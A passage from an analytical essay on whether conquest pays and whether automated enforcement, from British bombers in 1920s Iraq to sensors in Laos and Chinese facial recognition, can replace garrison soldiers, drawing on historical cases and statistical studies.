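One objection is that Liberman leaves out the largest costs. Alex Danchev's review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), called Liberman's definition of profit too narrow. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, Hitler's conquests united a stronger coalition against him, and Japan's expansion led to a war with the United States. Soviet control of eastern Europe helped create NATO and an expensive arms race.

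Liberman acknowledges all this, and Brooks points out that Liberman deliberately excluded the costs of conquest and of retaliation by other countries. Liberman accepts that conquest typically doesn't pay once they are counted. Danchev's wider account is the right one for a government deciding whether to invade a neighbor, but Liberman's is better for the narrower question of whether a population costs more to hold than it yields. Liberman's would also be the relevant one for a conqueror with no rivals left.

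Brooks makes two objections that apply even to the narrow account. The first is selection bias. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had conquered firmly enough to start extracting wealth. A population that fights hard against invasion is less likely to be in that group, and probably also harder to rule. France collapsed in six weeks in 1940 and then cooperated, but Brooks suspects that Britain would have resisted occupation much more if Germany had conquered it. If so, Liberman's cases show what a conqueror can get from people who are relatively easy to rule.

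His second objection concerns the Soviet empire in eastern Europe, Liberman's only case from after the Second World War. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany immediately after the war but little from the other countries it occupied. Later it subsidized them. A RAND study estimated that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, with 64 percent of that, or about 1.9 percent of output, going to eastern Europe. In 1988 a report putting the subsidy to eastern Europe at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

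Liberman replies that the subsidies were smaller than what the eastern European countries spent on their own armies, and that those armies added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that the Soviet Union could have relied on Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops in a war, after what it had done to those countries. His doubt seems reasonable, though no such war took place to test it.

Liberman and Brooks also disagree about why eastern Europe stayed quiet. The Soviet Union intervened there on a large scale only three times, and Liberman infers from this that its troops were mainly facing NATO rather than keeping order. Brooks thinks eastern Europeans may have stayed quiet because of the troops or because of the subsidies. If the troops were the reason, most of them belong in the cost of holding the region, and the occupation was much more expensive than Liberman calculates. Counting interventions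 can't settle the disagreement, because there would also be few of them if the troops were deterring revolts.

### Whether modern economies are worth taking

Liberman thinks modern economies are more profitable to conquer because they have more wealth to take and because few of their people grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued that they are less profitable. Advanced economies need a free flow of information, he wrote, but an occupier would have to ban personal computers, photocopiers and foreign publications to stop people from organizing, and this would ruin the economy it had captured.

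Liberman's reply was an early version of the case for automated enforcement. He argued that bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computer databases help a police state more than they help its opponents. Brooks accepts this but thinks advanced economies have become less profitable to conquer for reasons unrelated to resistance.

One reason is that much of their wealth is in people's skills. An occupier can ship machines home, but many are worth much less without the workers trained to use them. Skilled people may also flee, though Brooks admits that a conqueror who strikes quickly and closes the borders could stop most of them. New products also need risky investment, and investors hold back when a ruler could confiscate their profits. A foreign conqueror answers to no voters or courts in the conquered country, so its promises are hard to believe. It could pay for the investment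 itself, but would then have less to spend at home.

Knowledge work is also harder to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or stalling. The occupier therefore has to watch knowledge workers more closely, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation. Automated surveillance might help less here than it does with saboteurs, because software can record every keystroke without detecting that someone is withholding his best ideas.

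Brooks's other main argument is that companies have spread their production across many countries. A conqueror used to get a whole car industry when it took a country that made cars. Now it might get only a transmission factory, and would have to build the other parts itself, buy them abroad, or sell transmissions to foreign companies that would soon look for a safer supplier. Research is also spread out, through alliances such as the one IBM, Siemens and Toshiba formed in 1992 to develop a new chip. Money is even easier to move. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its agents searched the computers in downtown Kuwait City for bank deposits and found that the cash had already gone abroad electronically.

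Countries can also get many of the benefits of conquest by investing instead. In 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, which Brooks uses to help explain why the United States had no interest in conquering Canada. This explains why rich countries don't want to conquer, but it has little bearing on whether they could profit from an occupation.

Brooks had almost no cases to test his arguments against, because nobody had conquered a highly advanced country since 1945. He says that none of the arguments is decisive alone and that together they apply only to the most advanced economies. Some would also weaken as the conqueror took more countries. An occupier of every country in a supply chain would control all of its production, and investors would have nowhere safer to put their money. But as long as the conqueror needed engineers, it would still have difficulty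 getting good work out of unwilling ones.

### Why an expensive army makes conquest unprofitable

Oil fields are a better test of whether conquest pays, since a conqueror needs few creative workers to pump oil. Iraq tried to take Kuwait's oil in 1990, but rich countries with much stronger armies have not tried to take the Gulf's reserves for themselves. *Crude Calculations* offers an economic explanation. The cost of conquering and holding a territory is:

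cost = number of military assets needed × opportunity cost of each asset

An asset here is a soldier or a piece of equipment. A richer country has better weapons, so it needs fewer soldiers, but each soldier could have earned more in a civilian job. Which effect is larger depends on whether a country's inventions improve its army or its civilian economy more. The paper documents that investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian uses since at least 1950, so conquest should have become less profitable as countries got richer.

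To illustrate this effect, suppose that civilian productivity grows by 2 percent a year and the effectiveness of each soldier by 1 percent. After 70 years, one soldier can do the work of two, but the civilian output lost by employing him has quadrupled, so the same conquest would cost twice as much in lost output.

The paper then estimates how profitable conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves would be for the United States and for Iraq, whose productivity is far lower. Higher productivity reduced the number of assets needed but raised the opportunity cost of each one, and the second effect was larger. The paper concludes that conquest is now generally unprofitable for high-productivity countries. By this measure, conquering the Gulf's oil would have been more profitable for Iraq than for the United States, because Iraq's soldiers and equipment had less valuable civilian uses.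 But an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after seven months, the kind of cost Danchev accused Liberman of ignoring.

These estimates rely on the costs of comparable wars. If those wars cost more than a ruthless conquest would, the paper understates how profitable conquest would be. A conqueror who wanted just the oil could also save money by guarding only the wells, pipelines and ports. It is hard to say whether such savings would turn a loss into a profit, because pipelines are easy to sabotage and people in the unguarded cities would be free to organize.

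The same reasoning helps explain why Germany and Britain did better than the United States did in Iraq. Germany staffed its garrison in France with men who were too old or unfit for the front, so it gave up little by leaving them there. Britain hired Indian soldiers at Indian wages. The United States, one of the richest countries in the world, used its own highly trained volunteers.

The trend would reverse if military technology improved faster than civilian productivity. Suppose a conquest costs two and a half times what it yields, and the yield stays the same. If each military asset became 4 percent more effective a year and civilian productivity grew by 2 percent, the conquest would break even after about 47 years. If military effectiveness grew by 10 percent a year instead, it would take about 12 years.

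Cameras and face recognition could cause this kind of shift if they made each enforcer much more effective but raised productivity less in the rest of the economy. It is less clear that general-purpose robots would, since the same improvement would also make them better at building houses and so raise the opportunity cost of using them as guards.

### Ukraine and Gaza

The war in Ukraine shows how much a conquest can destroy of what it captures. In February 2025 the World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Commission and the United Nations estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion over ten years, nearly three times the country's output in 2024. The estimate covers the whole country, of which Russia holds only about a fifth, but the damage is heaviest in the regions near the front, including Donetsk and Luhansk, which Russia has mostly taken. The siege of Mariupol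 in 2022 wrecked the Azovstal steelworks, one of the largest in Ukraine. Russia must either pay for repairs in such places or accept that they will produce little.

In May 2024 the Israeli press reported on a defense establishment document that put the cost of a military government in Gaza at about 20 billion shekels a year, or more than $5 billion. Gaza's entire economy produced only about $3 billion a year before the war, so the cost would have to fall by at least 40 percent to match that output. In February 2025 the World Bank, the United Nations and the European Union put the cost of recovery and reconstruction in Gaza at $53 billion, about 18 years of its prewar output. Israel could leave the rebuilding to others, and it has security reasons for wanting control of Gaza.

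## Earlier attempts to replace garrisons with machines

Three governments in the twentieth century used machines to hold or seal off territory with fewer soldiers than the job seemed to need. Britain policed Iraq with bombers from 1922, France put an electrified fence along Algeria's border with Tunisia in 1957, and the United States scattered electronic sensors across southern Laos from 1967.

### British air control in Iraq

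Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War and then struggled to pay for its garrison there. In August 1919 the garrison had 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops, according to the historian David Omissi. Iraq had roughly three million people, so this was about 35 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. By early 1920 Britain had cut the force, but it still cost about £18 million a year. Winston Churchill, the minister for both the army and the air force, thought aircraft armed with gas bombs could police the country, supported by as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian soldiers. The two-year-old Royal Air Force (RAF) welcomed the idea because it needed a peacetime role and the army and navy wanted to absorb it.

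A revolt in the summer of 1920 made the government more eager to save money. At its height about 131,000 tribesmen were fighting. Corum, in *Air Control*, puts the cost of defeating them at £40 million and British and Indian losses at more than 1,000 soldiers killed or missing. About 8,450 Iraqi rebels died. Hoffman (1989), in *British Air Power in Peripheral Conflict, 1919-1976*, gives a cost of only £100,000, which can't be right because the garrison already cost £18 million a year.

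The RAF took command in Iraq in October 1922 with eight squadrons and four companies of armored cars. Its main method, bombing, replaced the punitive expedition, in which soldiers marched to a rebellious tribe's villages, burned houses and crops, and marched home. Aircraft could do similar damage within hours and had no supply line for the tribe to attack. Official policy was to warn a village, give people time to leave, and then bomb the houses to disrupt normal life, but pilots often gave no warning. Arthur Harris, who commanded a squadron there, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its people.

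MERIP's *David Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of Omissi's book, reports that British military spending in Iraq fell from over £20 million to under £3.5 million in 1925, a cut of more than 80 percent. Aircraft did not produce all of these savings. Britain had 420,000 men in Iraq at the end of the war and about 60,000 when the revolt began, so most of the reduction in troops came before the RAF took over. Some of the remaining cost also moved to other budgets. India paid for the Indian battalions that stayed, six of them in the summer of 1923, and Iraqi taxes paid for the local soldiers. These soldiers and the police numbered about 15,000, or 5 per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting British or Indian troops.

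Iraqis adapted to the bombers. *Drones* (Satia, 2014) describes people taking cover in watercourses and behind hillocks, in a country the British had expected to be flat and empty, with nowhere to hide. Pilots sometimes missed whole sections of Bedouin tribes on the move, and it was not unusual for them to bomb the wrong town. Kurdish rebels camouflaged their camps, moved at night and posted lookouts who sent smoke signals when aircraft approached. The RAF bombed Suleimaniya, the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for several months without noticeably weakening his supporters' morale. Driving him out took three years of combined air and ground operations. When he returned in 1930, the British banned bombing villages because it would probably win him support, and the Iraqi army sent two mounted columns after him.

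Historians disagree about what kept order. Omissi concluded that by 1925 air control had clearly maintained British influence without the expense of an army garrison. Corum objects that aircraft alone did not put down any of Iraq's serious rebellions, and that RAF accounts gradually left out the soldiers who had fought the rebels. Satia considers the experiment a failure because the aircraft could not deliver the all-seeing surveillance their supporters had promised.

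These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because each historian judges the aircraft on a different task. Britain kept a friendly government in power cheaply, and the RAF stayed in Iraq until the revolution of 1958. But the aircraft could not watch a whole country or win a war without soldiers.

Pilots also could not tell who was hostile. John Glubb, a British officer who served with the RAF in Iraq, explained that a marching column rarely had this trouble, because friendly villages sent out delegations and hostile ones opened fire. A pilot saw only villages, flocks and tents. The RAF therefore posted junior officers around the country to get to know each district and guide aircraft to the right targets. Hoffman considers the information from these officers and the local troops a key part of air control's success, and Satia describes the agents on the ground as indispensable.

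The men on the ground relied on the aircraft too. Sluglett (1976), in *The Royal Air Force in Iraq*, describes how officials tried in 1923 to collect taxes in the Samawa district for the first time in many years. They summoned the sheikhs of several sections of the Bani Huchaim tribes at 48 hours' notice and demanded a deposit as a guarantee of good behavior. Two of the three who came said that they had long ago lost control of their people. The RAF then bombed the area for two weeks and killed 144 people. In 1925 small police columns, supported by aircraft, counted the same tribes' sheep for the animal tax and met no opposition. A British officer in the district wrote in 1930 that whole sections of the tribes might help their relatives resist the police if they did not fear bombing. Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, said in 1925 that without British aircraft "the whole structure would inevitably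 fall to pieces".

Corum thinks the effect of bombing was usually very temporary, and that a tribe would raid again within a year or so. The fear in Samawa lasted longer, perhaps because its people were exceptionally poor and had no larger political aim. The Kurds, by contrast, had mountains and a border to cross, and they wanted their own state.

On this evidence, aircraft probably saved money by letting a small ground force control more territory. An army needs soldiers in or near every district it wants to control, but the same few squadrons could threaten all those districts. General Aylmer Haldane, who commanded the British troops during the 1920 revolt, thought that the sudden arrival of aircraft could stop unrest from spreading unless the whole country rebelled at once. The garrison was therefore cheap partly because Iraqis rarely rebelled together after 1920.

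Bombing was less useful for raising revenue from the territory. An RAF intelligence officer reported in 1924 that the Samawa tribes had little or no money, and threatening them with more bombs could not change that. Sluglett argues that air power became a substitute for administration because attacking a district was quicker than investigating its grievances. Glubb had suggested talking to local leaders about their water shortage, which would have cost less than bombing and might have left them with more to tax.

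### The Morice Line

France already had a large army in Algeria when it began fencing the borders. The National Liberation Front (FLN), which had been fighting for independence since 1954, brought in weapons and trained men from Tunisia and Morocco. France first built a fence on the Moroccan border, then started another on the Tunisian border in June 1957. The Tunisian fence became known as the Morice Line, after the defense minister André Morice. Chemins de mémoire's *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, a French government history, describes two parallel fences, electrified and mined, on either side of a railway and completed by the end of 1957.

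The fences slowed raiders down and raised the alarm so that French troops could reach a breach before many fighters got through, but they could not stop a determined group by themselves. In the remote southern sector, helicopters carried the troops. *The Battle on the Frontiers*, an article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, reports that FLN raiders tried high-tension wire cutters from Germany, insulated ramps, tunnels and explosives. They also tried to hold the ground around a breach long enough for reinforcements to cross. Groups that went around the southern end of the line had to cross open desert, where French aircraft killed them in large numbers.

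The barrier seems to have worked. The FLN's army received about 1,000 weapons in May 1957, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, but between January and April 1958 French forces progressively cut off its reinforcements in the Battle of the Borders. The barrier was only part of the effort, since the French navy also intercepted arms shipments at sea.

Chemins de mémoire also credits the growing isolation of Algeria with a 25 percent fall in rebel violence in 1957. This is weaker evidence for the Morice Line, because the line was under construction from June until the end of that year. French troops were also fighting hard inside the country, and rebel losses rose from 16,500 in 1956 to 33,000 in 1957.

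The barrier still needed many soldiers, 80,000 across the whole system according to Weapons and Warfare. If all of them were on the 450 kilometers of the Tunisian border, there were about 180 per kilometer, or one man on duty every 17 meters in eight-hour shifts. If the count includes the 700 kilometers along Morocco, there were about 70 per kilometer. The rest of the army was as busy as before. According to Country Studies, General Raoul Salan divided Algeria into sectors late in 1957 and gave each a permanent garrison, which sharply reduced FLN terrorism but tied down many troops. France also recruited Algerian auxiliaries, known as harkis, eventually about 150,000 of them. The fence saved soldiers only in that watching the same border without it would have taken more.

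The army also cleared civilians out of the border zones. Jadaliyya's *Photographing Confinement* links the line to a rapid and massive expansion of the camps where France confined displaced villagers. An empty zone makes detection much easier, because anyone inside it is a suspect. But the villagers lost their farms, and France had to guard them somewhere else. A count of the soldiers on the fence leaves out both burdens.

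The Morice Line worked as France intended, but closing the border couldn't determine who would govern Algeria. After France left in 1962, the FLN forces that the line had kept out entered the country and soon dominated its government.

### The sensor barrier in Laos

The American barrier took the place of soldiers the United States could not send. North Vietnam supplied its forces in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not station large numbers of ground troops there. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*, the White House also restricted attacks on the supplies while they were still in North Vietnam, because it feared escalating the war. Pilots therefore had to look for the supplies in small loads on jungle roads.

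In 1966 the Jasons, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, they thought it could perhaps be in place about a year after approval, using mostly available parts. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, did not wait for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the idea. He had also wanted a barrier with soldiers along the border between the two Vietnams, according to the Air Force's history *The War against Trucks*. The system in Laos, which the military named Igloo White, began operating in late 1967.

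The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes a system with three parts. Aircraft dropped sensors along the trail. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a center in Thailand. Staff there interpreted the data and passed targets to commanders, who sent planes to attack. The Air Force dropped about 20,000 sensors, according to Correll's magazine article on the program.

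Igloo White cost between $1 billion and $1.7 billion to design and build, and about $1 billion a year to run for five years, according to Wikipedia's *Operation Igloo White*. That would total between $6 billion and $6.7 billion. The yearly figure is plausible, because the scientists behind the program had expected it to cost about $800 million a year. An early Air Force report, *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, calls the program "exceedingly costly and complex". A billion dollars was less than 5 percent of annual American spending on the Vietnam War at its peak. The program didn't replace much of that spending, since more than 500,000 American troops were in South Vietnam while the sensors were operating.

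Pilots claimed to have destroyed many trucks, but the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted 75 percent of those claims, according to an Air Force Magazine account quoted in the blog flyingpenguin's *USAF Operation Igloo White*. The magazine calls the discount arbitrary, so the lower number isn't a measurement either. Nobody could send a patrol to count the wrecks, because the United States had built the system to avoid having soldiers there.

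North Vietnam could repair roads, open new ones, and use bicycles and porters as well as trucks. It invaded South Vietnam with tanks and heavy artillery in the spring of 1972, after more than four years of Igloo White. The sensors and bombing may have delayed the invasion or made it smaller, but they didn't close the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

### Borders, punishment and towns

These cases suggest that machines can punish people at a distance but can't govern towns, and that they can close a border only with the help of a physical obstacle and nearby soldiers. The Morice Line and Igloo White both detected people crossing, but only the Morice Line largely closed the border. France had a physical obstacle and soldiers close enough to reach a breach. The United States had neither in Laos, and the trucks could be under the trees by the time aircraft arrived. A modern barrier can fail in the same way,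 as when Hamas broke through Israel's heavily automated fence around Gaza in October 2023 and troops took hours to reach some of the places under attack.

Britain punished people in Iraq from the air, but it depended on officers on the ground to choose the right village. It also depended on the isolation of the people being bombed, who, Corum points out, had no direct contact with Parliament or the press. Even so, critical newspaper stories about the bombing made the Labour government of 1924 uneasy. In the same period, the deputy chief of the Air Staff suggested removing passages from the report on Samawa before other departments saw it, because readers might think the RAF had provoked a quarrel with a quiet district.

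The evidence on towns comes mainly from Palestine, where Arabs rebelled against British rule from 1936 to 1939. Harris, by then the RAF's commander there, proposed dropping a 250- or 500-pound bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn". The army refused and sent thousands of soldiers instead. Palestine was more urban than Iraq and better connected to the outside world, and Corum thinks the refusal saved the RAF from a grand failure. Hoffman concludes from British campaigns between 1919 and 1976 that air strikes were useless in conflicts where towns played a prominent part.

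These cases show that bombers are a poor tool for governing towns, but they show little about other machines. A bomber can't arrest one man in a crowded street or guard a power station, and nobody in these cases had a machine that could. In Iraq, local police did that work. They also counted the sheep in Samawa, the closest example of government by machine.

Three cases chosen because they are famous can't establish a general rule. All three powers eventually left, but for reasons that went well beyond their machines. None of them tried to hold a matching territory without machines, so it is impossible to say how many soldiers the machines saved. Adding East Germany's border with West Germany, where fences, mines and tens of thousands of guards kept most people in for decades, would make barriers look more effective, though not much cheaper.

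The people who reported the results often had a stake in them. The RAF needed a success in Iraq to survive as a separate service, and American air commanders used counts of destroyed trucks to show that their campaign was working. Users of automated enforcement and the companies that sell it would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

Some of the failures came from technology that has since improved greatly. Many British aircraft had no bombsights. When the RAF attacked villages on India's Northwest Frontier in November 1928, 102 of the 182 bombs it dropped missed the villages. Guided weapons would have hit many more of their targets, and drones can watch a place for hours, which no pilot of the 1920s could do. The sensors in Laos detected sound and vibration, and analysts often had to guess the cause, whereas a modern camera with image-recognition software can usually tell a truck from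 a buffalo. Better equipment might also have reduced the number of soldiers needed to patrol the Morice Line.

Better sensors and weapons would have helped much less with the other problems. They would not have given the Samawa tribes money to pay their taxes or made the Kurds content with rule from Baghdad. They might have identified the man who fired on a patrol, but the RAF's officers also had to learn which sheikh controlled which village and what he was angry about. Cameras can collect some of this information, and intercepted phone calls can provide much more of it than any source the RAF had.

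Automation can also move people away from the front without removing the need for their labor. Satia found that nearly 200 people supported a single patrol by an American Predator or Reaper drone, including the crews who launched it and the analysts who processed its video. Software that could analyze the video on its own would eliminate many of those jobs, which neither the RAF's bombers nor the sensors in Laos could do.

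## Statistical studies of surveillance and remote force

Statistical studies of insurgency and unrest can compare hundreds of wars, districts or months. Many start from the identification problem, so they are relevant to whether sensors and software could provide the information that now comes from informers.

### Why civilians inform

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2008), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built an economic model of this problem with three players. Rebels choose how much violence to commit. The government tries to minimize violence by spending on coercion and on services such as clinics and clean water. Civilians decide whether to tell the government what they know about the rebels. They inform if they prefer life under the government, including its services, to life under the rebels by enough to outweigh the danger and shame of informing. Attacks that hurt bystanders create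 more informers, so rebels have to limit their attacks.

The researchers tested the model with data on attacks, reconstruction spending and local conditions in Iraq. Violence fell where the coalition improved services, mainly through small projects and mainly after the surge began in 2007. They found no sign that another $26 billion spent on larger projects reduced violence locally. Berman guesses that the officials in charge of the large projects had less contact with residents and knew less about their needs.

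The timing makes the result harder to interpret because more American troops moved into Iraqi neighborhoods in 2007 and many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. People may have informed because they felt safer rather than because they had a new well.

In this model, a ruler has to provide services or protection to get information from residents. Cameras collect information even when residents don't want to help, so a ruler with good enough surveillance could cut the services and rely on coercion.

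### Mechanized armies that learned too little

Mechanization can also cut an army off from information. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) attribute to it a large decline in how often states defeat insurgencies. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards, while the win rate of weaker states fell from 80 percent to 33 percent.

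Their explanation is that nineteenth-century armies lived off the land. Soldiers who had to buy or steal food from villagers learned the language and the local quarrels, and found out who might work for them. A modern army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from outside, needs many of its soldiers to run and repair vehicles, and lives on large bases. As a result, it meets few civilians, struggles to tell which of them are insurgents, and drives people to the rebels by punishing the wrong people.

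Lyall and Wilson collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 that involved guerrilla tactics and at least 1,000 battle deaths. For 167 wars after 1917, they divided the government army's soldiers by its armored vehicles and sorted the armies into four groups. The least mechanized group had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized had between 11 and 108. Holding terrain, foreign aid to the rebels and several other factors constant, the most mechanized armies had a 50 percent lower chance of victory than the least mechanized, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 89 percent. Governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of their 32 wars after 1945, while the others won 41 of 103. Foreign occupiers had a 59 percent lower chance of winning than home governments, which fits the poor record of outside powers in Kneece and colleagues' sample.

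The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. One of the confidence intervals extends to a 155 percent fall in the chance of victory, which is impossible. The measure of mechanization also covers a country's whole army rather than the troops it sent to the war. And if heavily armed governments deter weak rebels, they fight only the strong ones, so they would win less often even if vehicles did no harm. But Lyall and Wilson compared wars within the same decade to check whether some other change over time, such as decolonization, explained the result, and the result held.

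They also compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004:

| | 4th Infantry Division | 101st Air Assault Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Armored or other combat vehicles | 1,690 | 296 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 10 | 68 |
| Population of its area | 3.4 million | 6.4 million |
| Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants | 5.0 | 3.1 |

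The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, most of them on foot and some with Iraqi forces. It set up a telephone tip line and handed out the number on patrol. The task force built around the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, and most of its soldiers stayed in their vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judge the 101st a relative success and the 4th a relative failure.

They call this comparison suggestive rather than definitive, and there are good reasons for caution. Wilson had been the 101st's chief of plans, and the 4th had to control Saddam Hussein's home region. The 101st also had 161 helicopters to the 4th's 96, which doesn't fit well with the finding that helicopters are associated with defeat. The 101st's success didn't last. In November 2004, months after the division had handed over to a much smaller force, insurgents overran most of the police stations in Mosul, the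 largest city in its area.

Later work on Iraq complicates the claim about vehicles. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Van Wie describes two studies that he and Jacob Walden did of American and British units. Because units of different types rotated through Iraq, they could compare what happened under each type. They concluded that an army's equipment and how commanders use it both matter. A mechanized unit can park its vehicles and walk, although Lyall and Wilson would answer that it has fewer soldiers to spare for this.

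Tanks and troop carriers are poor stand-ins for an automated garrison because they protect soldiers and carry weapons but collect very little information about civilians. Lyall and Wilson's results are therefore better evidence about the value of information than about the value of machines. Lyall and Wilson claim that no technology could substitute for what soldiers learn on foot, but they were writing in 2009, before police forces could search millions of faces by computer.

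### Phones that helped rebels and phones that helped armies

Mobile phones can help either side in the informing model. Rebels can use them to organize attacks, and civilians can use them to report rebels without being seen at a police station. Armies can also intercept calls and locate phones.

Two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions about phone coverage and violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into grid squares about 55 kilometers across and compared phone coverage with the location of organized violence. Violence was substantially more likely in squares with coverage. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied the growth of Iraq's phone network between 2004 and 2009. Insurgent violence fell when coverage expanded, both across whole districts and around individual towers.

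Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count violence. The African study relied largely on news reports, and journalists hear about an attack more easily if witnesses have phones. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2016) compared news reports from Afghanistan with the U.S. military's own records and found that phone coverage made attacks more likely to reach the press. This could explain some of the African result, though probably not all of it. Soldiers in Iraq recorded attacks whether or not the area had coverage, so the Iraqi study largely avoids this problem. Its weakness is that phone companies chose where to build towers and may have built first where they expected violence to fall.

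Both results could also be correct. In Iraq, a tip could reach an army with well over 100,000 foreign soldiers and advanced equipment for intercepting calls. In much of rural Africa, there might be no police post within a day's drive, so phones mostly helped people who wanted to organize. The Taliban seem to have thought their situation was closer to Iraq's, since in 2008 they began forcing Afghan phone companies to shut down towers at night.

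If this explanation is right, easier communication strengthens whichever side can already act on what it hears. This is a problem for an occupier that wants to replace soldiers with surveillance, because the Iraqi results come from a country with many soldiers in it. The Iraqi study also can't separate the effect of tips from that of intercepted calls, and a machine garrison could easily intercept calls but might get few tips.

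### Drones over Pakistan

The United States used drones for both surveillance and strikes in Pakistan, where it had no garrison. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, Mir and Moore (2019) compared insurgent attacks in the area the program covered with attacks elsewhere in the country, before and after the program expanded. In the year before the expansion, the affected area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month. The program was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month, so it may have cut attacks by about half.

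The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole drop, and Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear. Insurgents who expected drones overhead traveled less, stayed off their phones and suspected each other of spying.

Bombing without close surveillance can make an insurgency stronger. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) studied American bombing in South Vietnam, where a computer program scored the security of each hamlet and rounded the score to a grade. Hamlets just above and below a rounding point were nearly identical, but those below it were bombed more. The extra bombing increased communist military and political activity and weakened local government.

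If insurgents moved into the areas of Pakistan that Mir and Moore used for comparison, attacks there would have risen and the program would look more effective than it was. Pakistan's government also cooperated with the United States for part of the period, so the result may not apply to an occupier without local help.

Attacks can fall while insurgents still control territory. After a decade of drone strikes, insurgents still held much of North Waziristan, the main target. In June 2014 Pakistan sent about 30,000 soldiers to retake it, and hundreds of thousands of residents fled. The strikes had made the insurgents less dangerous at low cost to the United States, but drones, like the RAF's bombers, could not be used to govern a town.

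### Facial recognition in China

China's police bought facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether it reduced unrest. They used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to find 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition software. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

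The researchers first showed that police bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, its police signed 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter, or about 0.7 of a contract compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Camera purchases followed the same pattern. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

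Because police buy facial recognition where people protest, a simple comparison would make it look as if the technology caused protests. Large armies can look ineffective for the same reason. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police chief can control. They did this in four steps:

1. They took daily records of 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder, wind and visibility, from the station nearest to each of 344 prefectures.
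2. They used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps the most useful predictors and drops the rest, to find which weather conditions predicted local unrest. Weather mattered mainly on days when there was unrest somewhere else in China, presumably because people then had something to protest about.
3. They added up the daily predictions to measure how far each quarter's weather favored unrest.
4. They tested whether weather that favored unrest produced less of it in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition.

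Their basic estimate, leaving out the terms that adjust for each prefecture and quarter, is:

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.01 × A − 0.23 × W × A

W is how much the weather favored unrest, and A is the police's accumulated stock of facial-recognition contracts. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average. The effect of the weather is therefore 0.92 − 0.23 × A, which is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of contracts and 0.69 in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. This reduction of a quarter is the paper's main result.

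Facial recognition worked better with cameras. A one-standard-deviation increase in the two combined cut the effect of weather on unrest by at least half, and by about 60 percent judging by the published coefficients. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This is good evidence that identification accounts for much of the reduction in unrest, since a camera without software mostly produces video that somebody has to watch.

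The researchers also checked whether something other than police surveillance could explain the result. Contracts that schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies signed with the same kind of company had no significant effect, so a government's general liking for new technology doesn't explain the result. Past unrest didn't change how people responded to the weather either. Controlling for earlier police hiring barely changed the estimate.

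These checks can't fully rule out other explanations because the purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. A police force that buys facial recognition after a protest may also recruit informers or threaten organizers, which the contracts would not record. According to MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, the researchers say they cannot directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest, although Beraja concludes that it "is effective in chilling unrest". The basic estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it reaches the 5 percent level in versions that control for population.

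Measuring unrest through news reports is another weakness. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and their counts closely match Radio Free Asia's. But surveillance might discourage witnesses from talking to reporters, in which case recorded unrest would fall by more than actual unrest.

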